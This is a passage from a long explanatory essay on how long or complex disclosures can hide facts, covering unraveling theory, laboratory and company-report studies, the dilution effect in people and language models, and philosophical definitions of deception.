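According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), the result requires that disclosure cost nothing and that buyers know every seller has the information. If some owners had never had their cars inspected, the owner of a bad car could pass for one of them. The argument also depends on buyers being able to read a report without effort.

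### When reading takes effort

Suppose the law now requires every owner to hand over a report, but owners can choose between one page and 200. A buyer who gets one page learns the car's value, *v*. A buyer who gets 200 pages finds the value with probability *f*. Otherwise she gives up and offers *L*, her estimate of what cars with long reports are worth on average. The owner can expect

- from a short report: *v*
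- from a long report: *fv* + (1 − *f*)*L*

As long as buyers sometimes give up, a long report raises the seller's expected price whenever *v* is less than *L*. If buyers infer nothing from the report's length, *L* is $6,000, the average for all five cars. With *f* at 0.2, the owner of the $2,000 car can then expect $5,200, even though she has obeyed the law and every page of her report is true.

Skeptical buyers would prevent this. They would realize that only the owners of the two cheapest cars gain from a long report, and would lower *L* to $3,000. The owner of the $4,000 car would then switch to a one-page report, and buyers would conclude that any car with a long report was the worst one, just as they would if the seller had stayed silent.

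A rational reader should treat length as a sign of bad news only if senders with bad news are more likely to write at length than senders with good news. Suppose one company in five has bad news, and 60% of those companies write long reports. If only 10% of the others do, a long report raises the chance that a company has bad news from 20% to 60%. If half of the others do, because their business is complicated or their lawyers are cautious, it raises the chance only to 23%. Readers also need an alternative to act on their suspicion. Someone who distrusts long terms of service gains little from that if every competing service has them.

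### An experiment with secret numbers

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this reasoning in a laboratory, where no sender had an innocent need for complexity. In the experiment, 294 people played 30 rounds in changing pairs. Each round, the computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully as a set of numbers that added up to it, and could choose how many to use, from 1 to 20. The computer then picked the numbers, all whole and between −10 and 10. The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Everyone played both roles and saw the secret number after each round.

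A sender with a 3 could therefore show a plain "3" or a table of 20 numbers that added up to 3. If unraveling had worked, every sender with more than a 1 would have sent a single number. Instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 chose 15 or more numbers over 72% of the time, while senders with a 9 or a 10 chose five or fewer about as often. The long reports helped the senders with low numbers, because receivers guessed too high by an average of 1.2 when the secret number was 1 and by 0.9 when it was 2.

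Some of that error was unavoidable. Nobody can guess below 1, so any wrong guess about a 1 is too high. Jin and colleagues simulated receivers who knew exactly how senders behaved but made ordinary arithmetic mistakes and sometimes guessed at random. For long reports of numbers from 1 to 3, the simulated receivers guessed too high by 0.71, almost as much as the real ones (0.77). The two groups differed more on the middle numbers, 4 to 6. The simulated receivers guessed too low by 0.18, because they knew that long reports usually meant low numbers, whereas the real receivers guessed too high by 0.10.

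Most of the real receivers knew this too. After the last round, the researchers asked them for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Their average answer was 2.5, which was too pessimistic compared with the true figure of 3.6. Only 12.6% of players were naive, meaning they overestimated the average. Yet during the game, receivers had guessed 4.2 on average when they saw such reports.

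Overconfidence explains the receivers' guesses better than naivety does. Of the 160 players who also took a test of adding up 20 numbers, about a third overestimated how many answers they had got right. A receiver who hurriedly adds up a long table and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom send long tables, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum. When Jin and colleagues added overconfidence to their simulation, its results came much closer to the real guesses, while adding naivety helped only a little. So a reader can know that length is a warning and still be misled because she trusts her own hasty reading.

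Adding numbers differs from reading prose, and the researchers leave open whether overconfidence matters as much for difficult language. In a related experiment, *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) found that vagueness also helped senders when receivers didn't think about the sender's motives.

### Evidence from company reports

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot look up the secret number, so they compare what companies write with how well they are doing. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, measured the length of annual reports and their score on the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text the first time:

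Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The sample had 55,719 reports filed from 1994 to 2004, with an average score of 19.4. Companies with lower earnings wrote reports that were longer and harder to read, even after Li adjusted for size, volatility, mergers and other ordinary reasons for complexity. Reports from companies that lost money scored 0.16 points higher than those from profitable companies, equal to about two months of schooling, and were about 20% longer. Li calls both differences small, but adding 20% to the median report of 23,122 words would add about 18 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute.

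Annual reports also print the year's earnings in tables, so foggy prose can do little to hide a bad year. It might do more to hide that a good year won't last. Li found that profits faded faster at companies with foggier reports. At a company whose report was at the 75th percentile of the Fog index, about five cents less of each dollar of profit carried over to the next year than at a company at the 25th. The link was stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, whose managers had more reason to delay bad news. But foggier reports did not predict lower share returns over the next four years, so investors apparently weren't fooled. Li calls the benefit to managers a puzzle.

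Other researchers have questioned how readability is measured. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), Loughran and McDonald argue that the Fog index suits business writing poorly because, for example, it counts "company" as a hard word. In *Primacy of Numbers*, Siano and Wysocki found that the amount of numbers in a text largely explains earlier findings about readability.

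Fabrizio and Kim (2019), in *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency*, found a more direct benefit from obscure writing. They studied about 1,000 submissions to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which rates firms on their environmental performance, from companies in more than 50 countries. Companies with more bad news to report used longer sentences and more jargon, and bad news hurt their ratings less when they wrote obscurely. The Gabelli School's *Faculty Research*, a profile of Kim, explains that the raters hesitate to penalize a company for what they can't clearly interpret. Unraveling depends on readers assuming the worst in such cases.

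Investors may be less forgiving. The University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good for both investors* describes an experiment in which 203 stock traders read about a fictitious sports retailer in either clear or unclear language. When results were poor, traders who read the unclear version made harsher judgments. According to the American Accounting Association (2017), the traders probably discounted the managers' optimism or gave more weight to outside sources, which receivers in the secret-number game did not have.

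Even professional investors can miss a change of wording. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared American companies' filings from 1995 to 2014 with those from a year earlier. One example is Baxter, a maker of medical products, whose annual report for 2008 warned of possible "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pump. The next report, filed in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react for two months. Then *The New York Times* reported that regulators were clamping down on such pumps and, ten days later, that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

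The pattern held across companies. An investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their filings least and sold short those that had changed them most would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard risk models predict. An investor who considered only changes to the section on risks would have earned over 22% a year more. The effect was weaker for filings that more investors had downloaded together with the previous year's version, which suggests that comparing the two helped.

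Cohen and colleagues give good evidence that readers overlook facts that companies have disclosed, but not that the companies meant to hide them. Baxter, for example, made its warning stronger. The study's findings may also help explain why Li found no effect on share returns. An investor can see at once that a report is hard to read and allow for it, but has to compare it with last year's to notice a new adjective.

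### Complexity that informs

Managers do not seem to use complexity only to hide bad news, since companies with the best news do not file the simplest reports. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, sorted companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved around the announcement. Reports were more complex in both the best and the worst groups than in the middle, although the differences were slight, at most about 0.2 points on the Fog index.

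To explain this U-shape, they built a model in which a manager has to make a report more complex to make it more informative. Every investor can understand a simple report, but it leaves much out. Only experts can understand a complex one and tell whether it is informative or padded. Everyone else sees only that it is complex. In one numerical example, half of the investors are experts:

| Report | Who can understand it | Chance that it reveals the news to them | Chance that an average investor learns the news |
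|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Everyone | 30% | 30% |
| Complex and informative | Experts | 100% | 50% |
| Complex and padded | Experts | 30% | 15% |

A manager with excellent news wants as many investors as possible to learn it, so she writes a complex but informative report. A manager with terrible news pads her report. A manager with moderately bad news might also like to pad, but investors would then suspect that the news was terrible, so she keeps her report simple.

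Unraveling fails in this model because some managers have no choice about how they write, perhaps because of regulation or the nature of their transactions. An investor therefore can't be sure that a complex report comes from a manager with something to hide. Aghamolla and Smith show that an equilibrium always exists in which complex reports are good news on average and simple ones are bad news. Under some conditions, a second equilibrium exists in which simple reports can be good news. An investor who marks down every company with a complex report could easily be wrong.

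### Long documents without a plan to hide

The U-shape doesn't prove that managers choose complexity strategically either. An unusually good or bad quarter often follows a merger, a lawsuit or a new product, all of which take some explaining. In Li's sample, company size explained report length better than any other factor. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate two sources of complexity in earnings calls, technical detail and obfuscation. They argue that technical detail narrows the gap between what different people know about a company and obfuscation widens it, so a single readability score mixes opposite effects.

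Motives can also produce differences in clarity without anyone trying to confuse readers. Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018), in *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, ran an experiment with experienced managers. The managers' reports of bad news were harder to read than their reports of good news, but only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Most of the difference arose because they put more effort into writing good news clearly. This is a serious problem for studies like Li's, which compare good and bad years and can't separate extra effort to be clear in good years from deliberate obscurity in bad ones.

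Fear of lawsuits makes documents longer whether the news is good or bad. Cohen and colleagues note that most shareholder class actions accuse a company of leaving out bad news. They also cite Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies revised their cautionary language more when their risk of being sued was higher, but did not remove it when the risk fell.

Suppose a 100-word warning has one chance in 10,000 of saving a company from a $5 million judgment. The warning is worth $500 to the company, far more than it costs to write. If the same is true of 199 more warnings, all 200 come to 20,000 words, or 80 minutes of reading. A reader with eight minutes will miss most of them, even though nobody tried to hide anything.

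In their 2019 book *Incomprehensible!*, the legal scholars Wendy Wagner and Will Walker blame the law for much of this length and complexity. In *Information overload in the legal sphere*, Walker and Wagner (2019) argue that lawmakers have pursued complete information on the assumption that "more is better", without ensuring that it is useful. Wagner calls the result a *comprehension asymmetry* in *Incomprehensibility and the Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). The sender understands the material better than the audience but has little reason to explain it. Because the law usually punishes omission but not excess, even well-meaning senders include too many details and leave the audience to sort them out.

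Her examples go beyond contracts and patents. Chemical manufacturers can swamp regulators with poor studies, and she and Walker write that after more than 40 years of regulation, little is known about the toxicity of most chemicals. In Congress, no rule requires that other members be able to understand a bill, so a powerful sponsor can rush through a bill they can't understand before opponents have analyzed it. According to The Regulatory Review, people who comment on a proposed regulation have to raise every conceivable objection to keep their right to sue over it later.

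These examples don't measure how much longer the law makes documents. The argument fits consumer contracts better than civil litigation, where judges can act against a document dump.

Wagner and Walker doubt that plain-English rules will help much, because a sender who wants to confuse people can slip a clear passage into a deliberately complicated text. They would require senders to show that their intended audience can reasonably understand the main message, and to bear the consequences if they can't show this. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, in *The Elusive Pursuit of Comprehensibility*, objects that even senders who try may be unable to make themselves understood. Many labels and disclosures have passed comprehension tests in the laboratory but failed to inform people in real markets.

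## The dilution effect: how irrelevant facts weaken relevant ones

Most of the methods of concealment described so far keep readers from reaching or understanding a fact, and more time would usually help. The *dilution effect* can lead even people who have read and understood a whole document to give an important fact too little weight. It is the tendency to draw weaker conclusions from *diagnostic* information, which bears on the question, when *nondiagnostic* information, which doesn't, appears beside it.

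The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named the dilution effect in 1981. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe one of their examples, in which people predicted a student's grade point average from the number of hours he studied each week. People drew strong conclusions when they knew only that he studied 3 hours, or 31. They moderated their predictions, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned facts such as how many plants he kept. Other people had rated those facts as completely irrelevant to grades.

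### Shanteau's beads

It is hard to be sure that an everyday detail is irrelevant. Keeping plants, for example, might be a sign of a tidy mind. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1970s experiment by Shanteau that avoids this problem by using two boxes of beads. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and box B was the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Each time two more beads had appeared, participants judged how likely it was that the experimenter was using box A.

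If both boxes are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

odds of box A = (7/3)<sup>white beads − red beads</sup>

Two white beads make the odds 49 to 9, or 84.5%. A white and a red bead together have the same chance of coming from either box (0.7 × 0.3), so they cancel out and the probability should stay where it was. Participants lowered it:

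| Beads drawn | Lead of white over red | Bayes' rule | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 2 | 84.5% | 69.3% |
| WWWR | 2 | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| WWWRWR | 2 | 84.5% | 60.6% |

The participants were too cautious from the start. After seeing two white beads, they gave an estimate of about 70%, which is what a single white bead justifies. That estimate was 15 points too low, and the two neutral pairs lowered it by nearly 9 more.

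The beads are an imperfect stand-in for irrelevant facts, because each bead is evidence by itself and only the pair is neutral. Both later judgments also came right after a red bead, so people who gave too much weight to the latest draw would have made the same mistake.

### Explanations

One explanation is that people average evidence when they should add it up. A neutral item adds nothing to a sum, but it pulls an average toward the middle. A simple averaging rule reproduces Shanteau's results closely. Count each white bead as 100 and each red bead as 0, and treat the starting opinion of 50% as if it were worth three beads:

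judgment = (3 × 50 + 100 × white beads) / (3 + all beads)

The rule gives 70.0%, 64.3% and 61.1%. The weight of three beads is chosen to match the first judgment, so only the other two test the rule. After ten neutral pairs, the rule would give a probability of 54%, although the correct answer would still be 84.5%.

Averaging and adding differ most clearly when extra evidence is weak but points the same way. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a witness who is confident she saw John Smith rob a bank, followed by one who saw only a man of Smith's height and race. The second witness should slightly strengthen the case, but people who hear both usually think Smith less likely to be guilty.

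Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues found in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (2013) that averaging explains only part of the effect. They blended photographs of two men and asked 19 students which man each blend looked more like. The top and bottom halves of each blend could resemble that man strongly or weakly. Students were less accurate when they saw a strong half joined to a weak one than when they saw the strong half alone, as averaging predicts. But they were more accurate with two weak halves than with one, where averaging predicts no gain. Dilution was greater when the researchers shifted the halves apart sideways, which made it harder to see the face as a whole.

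Nisbett and colleagues instead explained the effect by similarity to a stereotype. A student who studies 3 hours a week closely resembles most people's idea of a bad student. One who also plays tennis and keeps plants resembles it less. Peters and Rothbart tested this idea in two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, and concluded that the original details had weakened predictions because those details fitted the stereotype poorly. A detail that fits it well can make a prediction more extreme, even if it has no bearing on the outcome. This explanation works better for judgments about people than for judgments about beads.

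A third explanation is that people expect what they are told to be relevant, as it usually is in conversation. A participant told about a student's plants may reasonably assume that the researcher had a reason to mention them. Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, argue that this assumption accounts for part of the effect. They gave people good or bad information about a product and found that adding irrelevant information weakened the influence of both. If they are right, dilution is partly a sensible response to a speaker who breaks this convention. Readers of official documents would also be vulnerable, since they have good reason to think that a company or regulator included each item for a purpose.

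Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, question whether people combine evidence badly. They used simple visual material and asked participants how strongly each piece of evidence favored one answer over the other, so the researchers could check every judgment for accuracy. Participants judged the mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence correctly but overrated the relevant evidence when it stood alone, apparently because they assumed that the features they couldn't see favored the same answer.

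On this account, irrelevant details correct an exaggeration. But that can't explain the results of Shanteau's bead experiment, where participants underrated the first two beads before any neutral ones appeared, so the effects in the different experiments probably don't all have the same cause.

### Readers who expect to explain themselves

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people resist dilution better if they expect to justify their judgments. They told half of their 160 undergraduates to expect a taped interview about how they formed their impressions, and assured the others that their answers were confidential. Each participant predicted the grades of a student called Robert and estimated how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient called David was a child abuser. Some saw only relevant facts, such as Robert's hours of study or David's violent fantasies and drinking problem. Others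 also learned that Robert was cheerful and played tennis, or that David had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these extra details of no value.

The table shows how far the predictions were from an average student or an average person. Grades are in grade points, and the likelihood of abuse is on an 11-point scale.

| Prediction | Expected an interview? | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Reduction |
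|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | No | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Grades | Yes | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse | No | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Child abuse | Yes | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

When the students who expected an interview got additional relevant facts, they made more extreme predictions than the other students, so they were not just being cautious. They seem to have thought harder about all the information, including the useless part. One decided that Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial.

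This result is worrying for disclosure because the people who read documents most carefully are often those who must defend their conclusions, such as auditors and board members. But it comes from undergraduates judging strangers, with only about 20 students in each group in the table.

### Replications

Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, tested the best-known version of the effect in a preregistered study and found no dilution. They asked 796 people to predict students' grades, with or without details such as the student's cheerfulness. Because their sample was larger, their result deserves more weight than the early studies of grades. They did not test people who expected to explain their predictions, so Tetlock and Boettger's main finding may still be right, but half of that finding also concerns predicting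 grades.

Other recent studies did find dilution. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,535 people judged both good and bad characters less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details. The effect was more robust for bad characters. If this pattern carries over to organizations, dilution would favor those with something to hide.

Results from tasks like Shanteau's are mixed too. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Yourself* that LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that people who revised their estimates step by step largely ignored neutral evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues also ran their own preregistered experiment with 379 people. In one version, participants read ten clues about a series of thefts and, after each one, gave the probability that one of two suspects was guilty. Some clues named a suspect. The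 neutral clues described the investigation without naming either man, and participants knew that these clues were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group read the same story, but instead of each neutral clue they saw a message that there was no new information.

Participants changed their estimates by an average of 14 percentage points after a neutral clue, compared with 5 after a message that there was nothing new. Many who read neutral clues went straight back to 50%, even when the earlier evidence strongly favored one suspect. Among people who read neutral clues, 37% were best described by a rule of returning to 50% after every neutral item and otherwise updating more or less normally, compared with 9% of those who got the messages.

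Going back to 50% is a larger error than ordinary dilution. Some participants may have been rating the latest clue instead of the whole case, which would also produce 50%. The contrast between the two groups fits the conversational explanation well, because an openly uninformative message gives people no reason to look for a meaning.

Albertazzi and colleagues also simulated longer investigations. People who reset their estimates as often as the readers of neutral clues did would typically need 74 items to become 95% sure of the culprit, compared with 42 for people who got the messages. The researchers point out that someone could therefore deliberately delay a conclusion with true statements, which would all pass a fact-check.

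### Products and drug advertisements

*Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits* (Meyvis and Janiszewski, 2002) found that irrelevant details also made people less confident that a product would deliver the benefit they wanted, even after they had acknowledged that the details were irrelevant. The conversational explanation does not easily explain this, since these people no longer believed that everything they read was relevant.

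Irrelevant reasons also affect choices. In *The effect of irrelevant preference arguments on consumer choice*, Simonson, Nowlis and Simonson (1993) found that people are less likely to choose a product when given a reason to prefer it that doesn't apply to them, and more likely to choose it when given a reason to reject it that doesn't apply to them. A long list of warnings, many of which don't concern the reader, might therefore reassure her.

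The study that comes closest to testing a real disclosure used a drug advertisement. American rules require these advertisements to list a drug's most serious side effects and its most frequent ones, many of which are minor. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played 804 Americans a commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second commercial, and the others heard a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full commercial rated the side effects as less severe.

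Sivanathan and Kakkar found the same pattern in print with four other drugs, one of them invented. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings of severity were:

| Drug | Serious side effects only | Minor ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Xylopinol (invented) | 5.85 | 5.52 |

People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial recalled slightly more of the serious side effects (3.2 on average) than those who heard the shorter version (2.8). But people who remembered more of these effects rated the drug as more dangerous only if they had heard the shorter version.

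In some of the experiments, people also rated the overall risk of using the drug, or how safe it would be to take. They rated it as less risky or safer when the list also included minor side effects such as headaches, although an additional side effect can't make a drug safer. The lower ratings of seriousness may not be a mistake, because a person asked how serious a drug's side effects are may think of the typical one, and adding dry mouth to a list with suicidal thoughts does make the typical one milder.

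The effect is small, at 0.285 standard deviations pooled across the experiments. Someone who saw the short list would give a higher rating than someone who saw the long one about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The evidence that dilution helps sell drugs is weaker. The researchers inferred a benefit to the seller because people who thought the side effects were milder also tended to find the drug more attractive. They didn't find that people who saw the full list liked the drug more overall.

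Formatting removed the dilution effect without shortening the list. When the serious side effects of the invented drug appeared in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, people rated the full list as severely (5.84) as the list of serious effects alone.

### Tests on language models

Most tests of irrelevant text on AI language models count wrong answers, which is slightly different from measuring dilution, where a reader still leans toward the right answer but too weakly. Extra material can also distract a reader by suggesting a specific wrong answer, as it does with people. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, medical students diagnosed 27% of cases correctly, but only 11% when the description opened with a striking finding that pointed to a different diagnosis.

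*When to Stop Asking* (2026) comes closest to testing dilution. Researchers had models judge whether a medical case contained enough information to determine the answer. Irrelevant text made all five models more inclined to judge the information insufficient, even though the correct answer had not changed. The effect shrank substantially when the models reasoned before answering, but it didn't always disappear.

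*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) covers 38 models that took a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, and models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't reason.

How closely the irrelevant text resembles the question may partly explain the difference. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models reasoned more and did worse when the extra material was similar to the question, but that longer extra material didn't make them reason more. The models resemble Tetlock and Boettger's students, who searched Robert's hobbies for clues to his grades. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence disrupted models more if it came from the same field as the question.

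When it is clear which information is relevant, models can stay accurate despite a lot of irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles and found that most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules added, and several made no mistakes with 128. The models tested were mostly small ones that anyone can download.

Models don't share all the human errors. *BayesBench* (2026) adapts a task much like Shanteau's, and in its coin version larger models sometimes became overconfident, while his participants were too cautious. A model that reads a document for someone may therefore misjudge the evidence in a different direction than that person would.

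### Long documents

The experiments on people added a few details to a short description or spread ten clues over half an hour, which is far less material than a 200-page prospectus contains. The explanations also lead to different predictions about much heavier padding. Under the averaging rule, each further neutral item pulls the judgment closer to the middle. Tetlock and Boettger expected the effect to disappear when nobody could connect the extra material to the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter in a question about a student's grades. Padding should therefore dilute most when it looks relevant. A tattoo parlor's renovation emails in a property dispute waste a lawyer's time, but they are unlikely to change her opinion of the emails that matter.

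The effect should matter most when a reader forms one overall impression from many items, such as how risky a company or a drug is. A prospectus that describes ten serious risks and 290 minor ones is the closest equivalent to the drug advertisements. An investor who read all 300 might think the company safer than an investor who read only the ten serious ones, although no experiment described here tested a list that long. The effect should matter less to someone who wants to know whether a contract lets a company sell her data. Her main difficulty is finding the relevant clause. Once she does, the other clauses give her little reason to doubt what it says.

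Participants in the theft experiment could see the earlier clues each time they gave an estimate, but a reader on page 150 of a long document has to rely on memory or turn back. That could make dilution worse, or it could make her remember only the most alarming item. A sensible precaution is to judge the strongest evidence first and then adjust for the rest. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* examines this procedure with diamond prices, starting from the weight of the stone. The reader of a long document can do this only if she can tell which fact is strongest before reading the others.

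## Does burying a fact in a complete disclosure count as deception?

The full Cymbalta commercial contained nothing false, yet people who heard it rated the drug's side effects as milder than people who heard the shorter version. Suppose a seller lengthened its list of side effects to get this result. Many people would call this sneaky, but it is less clearly deception. That depends on whether a deceiver has to state something, whether the victim has to end up with a false belief, and whether the deceiver has to intend that belief.

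### What philosophers mean by deception

Someone who buries a fact among true statements isn't lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false with the intention that another person believe it. Deception is broader. It traditionally means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, and it doesn't require a statement. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as if leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief.

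True statements can deceive. Alexander and Sherwin (2003), in *Deception in Morality and Law*, retell the story of Saint Athanasius, who was rowing down a river when his persecutors caught up with him. They didn't recognize him and asked where Athanasius was. "He is not far from here," he replied, and they hurried on. Philosophers use the word *palter* for a true statement meant to mislead.

The philosopher Thomas Carson widened the traditional definition of deception. In his version, quoted in Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2020), a person deceives someone by intentionally causing her to believe, or go on believing, something false that the deceiver does not believe is true. So a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives a friend if he persuades her that it is safe when it is dangerous. James Edwin Mahon's encyclopedia entry adds the condition that the deceiver must work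 by bringing about evidence, so writing a misleading book counts but operating on someone's brain doesn't. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's much broader 1977 definition covers anyone who causes or allows another person to hold a false belief or lack a true one, even unintentionally.

| Definition | Must the victim have a false belief? | Must the deceiver intend it? | Must the deceiver state anything? |
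|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Yes, a new one | Yes | No |
| Carson | Yes, new or continuing | Yes | No |
| Mahon | Yes, new or continuing, and based on evidence the deceiver brought about | Yes | No |
| Chisholm and Feehan | No, lacking a true belief is enough | No | No |

Under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, almost any document that makes a reader miss something is deceptive. The engineers behind the Columbia slide would count as deceivers, so the definition doesn't distinguish strategic from inadvertent opacity. Carson's terms are more useful here. He says that people *mislead* others whenever they cause false beliefs, but *deceive* them only when they do so intentionally.

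### The argument that burying deceives

On the narrower definitions, the case against someone who buries a fact runs as follows:

1. The sender expects the reader to miss a material fact.
2. The sender arranges the text so that this happens.
3. The reader ends up with a false belief, and does not merely lack a true one.
4. The sender therefore deceives the reader.

The first premise is often easy to establish. A software company that knows how few shoppers open its license can expect nearly all of them to miss any clause in it. But expecting a result is different from intending it. Carson describes a witness who falsely testifies that he didn't see a murder because he fears the defendant will kill him. The witness knows the jury may believe him, but he needs only to say the words, so any false belief is a side effect. Similarly, a lawyer who adds 200 warnings to protect a company from lawsuits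 may expect readers to miss most of them, but she gains nothing when they do. The second premise therefore has to mean that the sender chose the arrangement *in order to* make the reader miss the fact.

That still leaves a gap, which shows in another of Carson's examples. A tax adviser knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. Carson calls this deception because the client clearly expects her to tell him, and so comes to believe that he can't save any more. In a review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon replies that the client's expectation doesn't prove that the adviser intended him to believe anything false, since she might just have wanted to avoid the extra work.

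A sender could likewise want a fact to go unnoticed without caring what the reader believes instead. In sales, though, the sender usually cares about both. A company that buries an alarming clause wants customers to sign, and they are more likely to sign if they think the contract is ordinary.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Every sentence in the document is true, so the false belief must come from somewhere else.

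### What length and placement imply

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people can learn more from a speaker than her words literally state because conversation depends on cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists the rules, or *maxims*, that he thought cooperative speakers follow. The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, Quality is to try to say only what is true, Relation is to be relevant, and Manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. Listeners assume that a speaker is following these maxims and draw conclusions from that. Grice called what a speaker suggests in this way a *conversational implicature*. The men chasing Athanasius assumed that someone who could give a more useful answer would have done so.

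Readers can draw similar conclusions from the layout of a document. A 40-page lease might say on page 31, between paragraphs about light bulbs and bicycle storage, that the landlord can end the lease at two weeks' notice. A tenant who assumes that the landlord is cooperating will expect the material around that sentence to be there for a reason (Quantity). If the paragraphs she samples on that page are housekeeping rules, she will assume the rest are too (Relation). She will also expect an orderly writer to put anything that might change her mind near the front (Manner). The layout thus falsely suggests that page 31 has no bearing on whether to rent the apartment, and if she skims the page and signs, she may well believe it.

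Burying a fact differs from telling a half-truth, which leaves something out. In *Lying and omissions*, Fallis discusses half-truths and other deceptive omissions by drawing on the first rule of Quantity, to say as much as the listener needs. The landlord followed that rule by including the clause in the lease, so he can answer a complaint by pointing to the page. But he broke the rule against saying more than necessary, along with the rules on relevance and order.

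Breaking a maxim misleads people only if they don't notice. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list four ways of failing to follow one: violating it, opting out of it, facing a clash between maxims, and flouting it blatantly. A landlord could opt out by writing on page 1, "These terms are in no particular order, and some of the later ones are important." The tenant could then infer nothing from a clause's position. A company faces a clash if the law requires it to disclose 300 risks, because it cannot be both complete and brief.

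The explanation also depends on readers expecting cooperation. The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* notes that some situations are not cooperative, and litigation is an obvious example. A lawyer who receives 800,000 pages from an opponent doesn't assume the important ones come first. She may never find a damaging email among them, but she is unlikely to conclude that none exists. The document dump mostly keeps her ignorant, which may break discovery rules without deceiving her in Carson's sense.

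Consumers fall somewhere in between. Many probably expect online terms to be long and one-sided. If so, they infer little from where a clause appears. They have more reason to trust the order of a document that starts with a summary, since a summary should contain what matters most.

### Hard cases

An honest but long-winded writer misleads readers if they come away with a false belief, but he doesn't deceive them under any of the three narrower definitions. He might still be at fault, though. Someone who has to warn people about a dangerous product should make the warning easy to find, and a writer who doesn't bother is careless even if he isn't trying to hide anything.

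If a sender buries a fact and the reader finds it anyway, he has only attempted to deceive her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, deception, unlike lying, has to succeed. In the Nejad case, the defense lawyers soon spotted the bank's letter, so even if the prosecutors meant to hide it, which they denied, the attempt failed. A sender who fails deserves about as much blame as one who succeeds, since he can't take credit for the reader's alertness.

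A reader who never opens the document can't infer anything from the position of a clause. Most of the students who joined NameDrop accepted its privacy policy without looking at it, so moving the most alarming clause to the first line would have made no difference to them. The policy's length could still have mattered if they skipped it because they expected it to be long. But any belief that NameDrop was harmless came from the sign-up page or from other social networks.

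The same text can deceive one reader and not another. Chanos, the fund manager, didn't learn the facts from Enron's footnotes, but they made him suspicious, so they did not deceive him about whether Enron was sound. A less experienced investor might have taken them for routine accounting. So when an expert finds a buried fact, this shows that the fact could be found, but not that the sender was honest with other readers.

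Sending a large set of documents with a good index is usually innocent, because the sender has made the important items easier to find. But a vague index can hide them. Suppose a carmaker hands over 50,000 documents, including tests in which the brakes failed. An index entry that says "brake failures, internal tests" helps the reader find those tests. An entry that says "miscellaneous engineering" is accurate, but it steers her away from them. If the carmaker chose those words for that purpose, the entry is a palter, meaning a true statement intended to mislead.

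### Would the sender mind if the reader found the fact?

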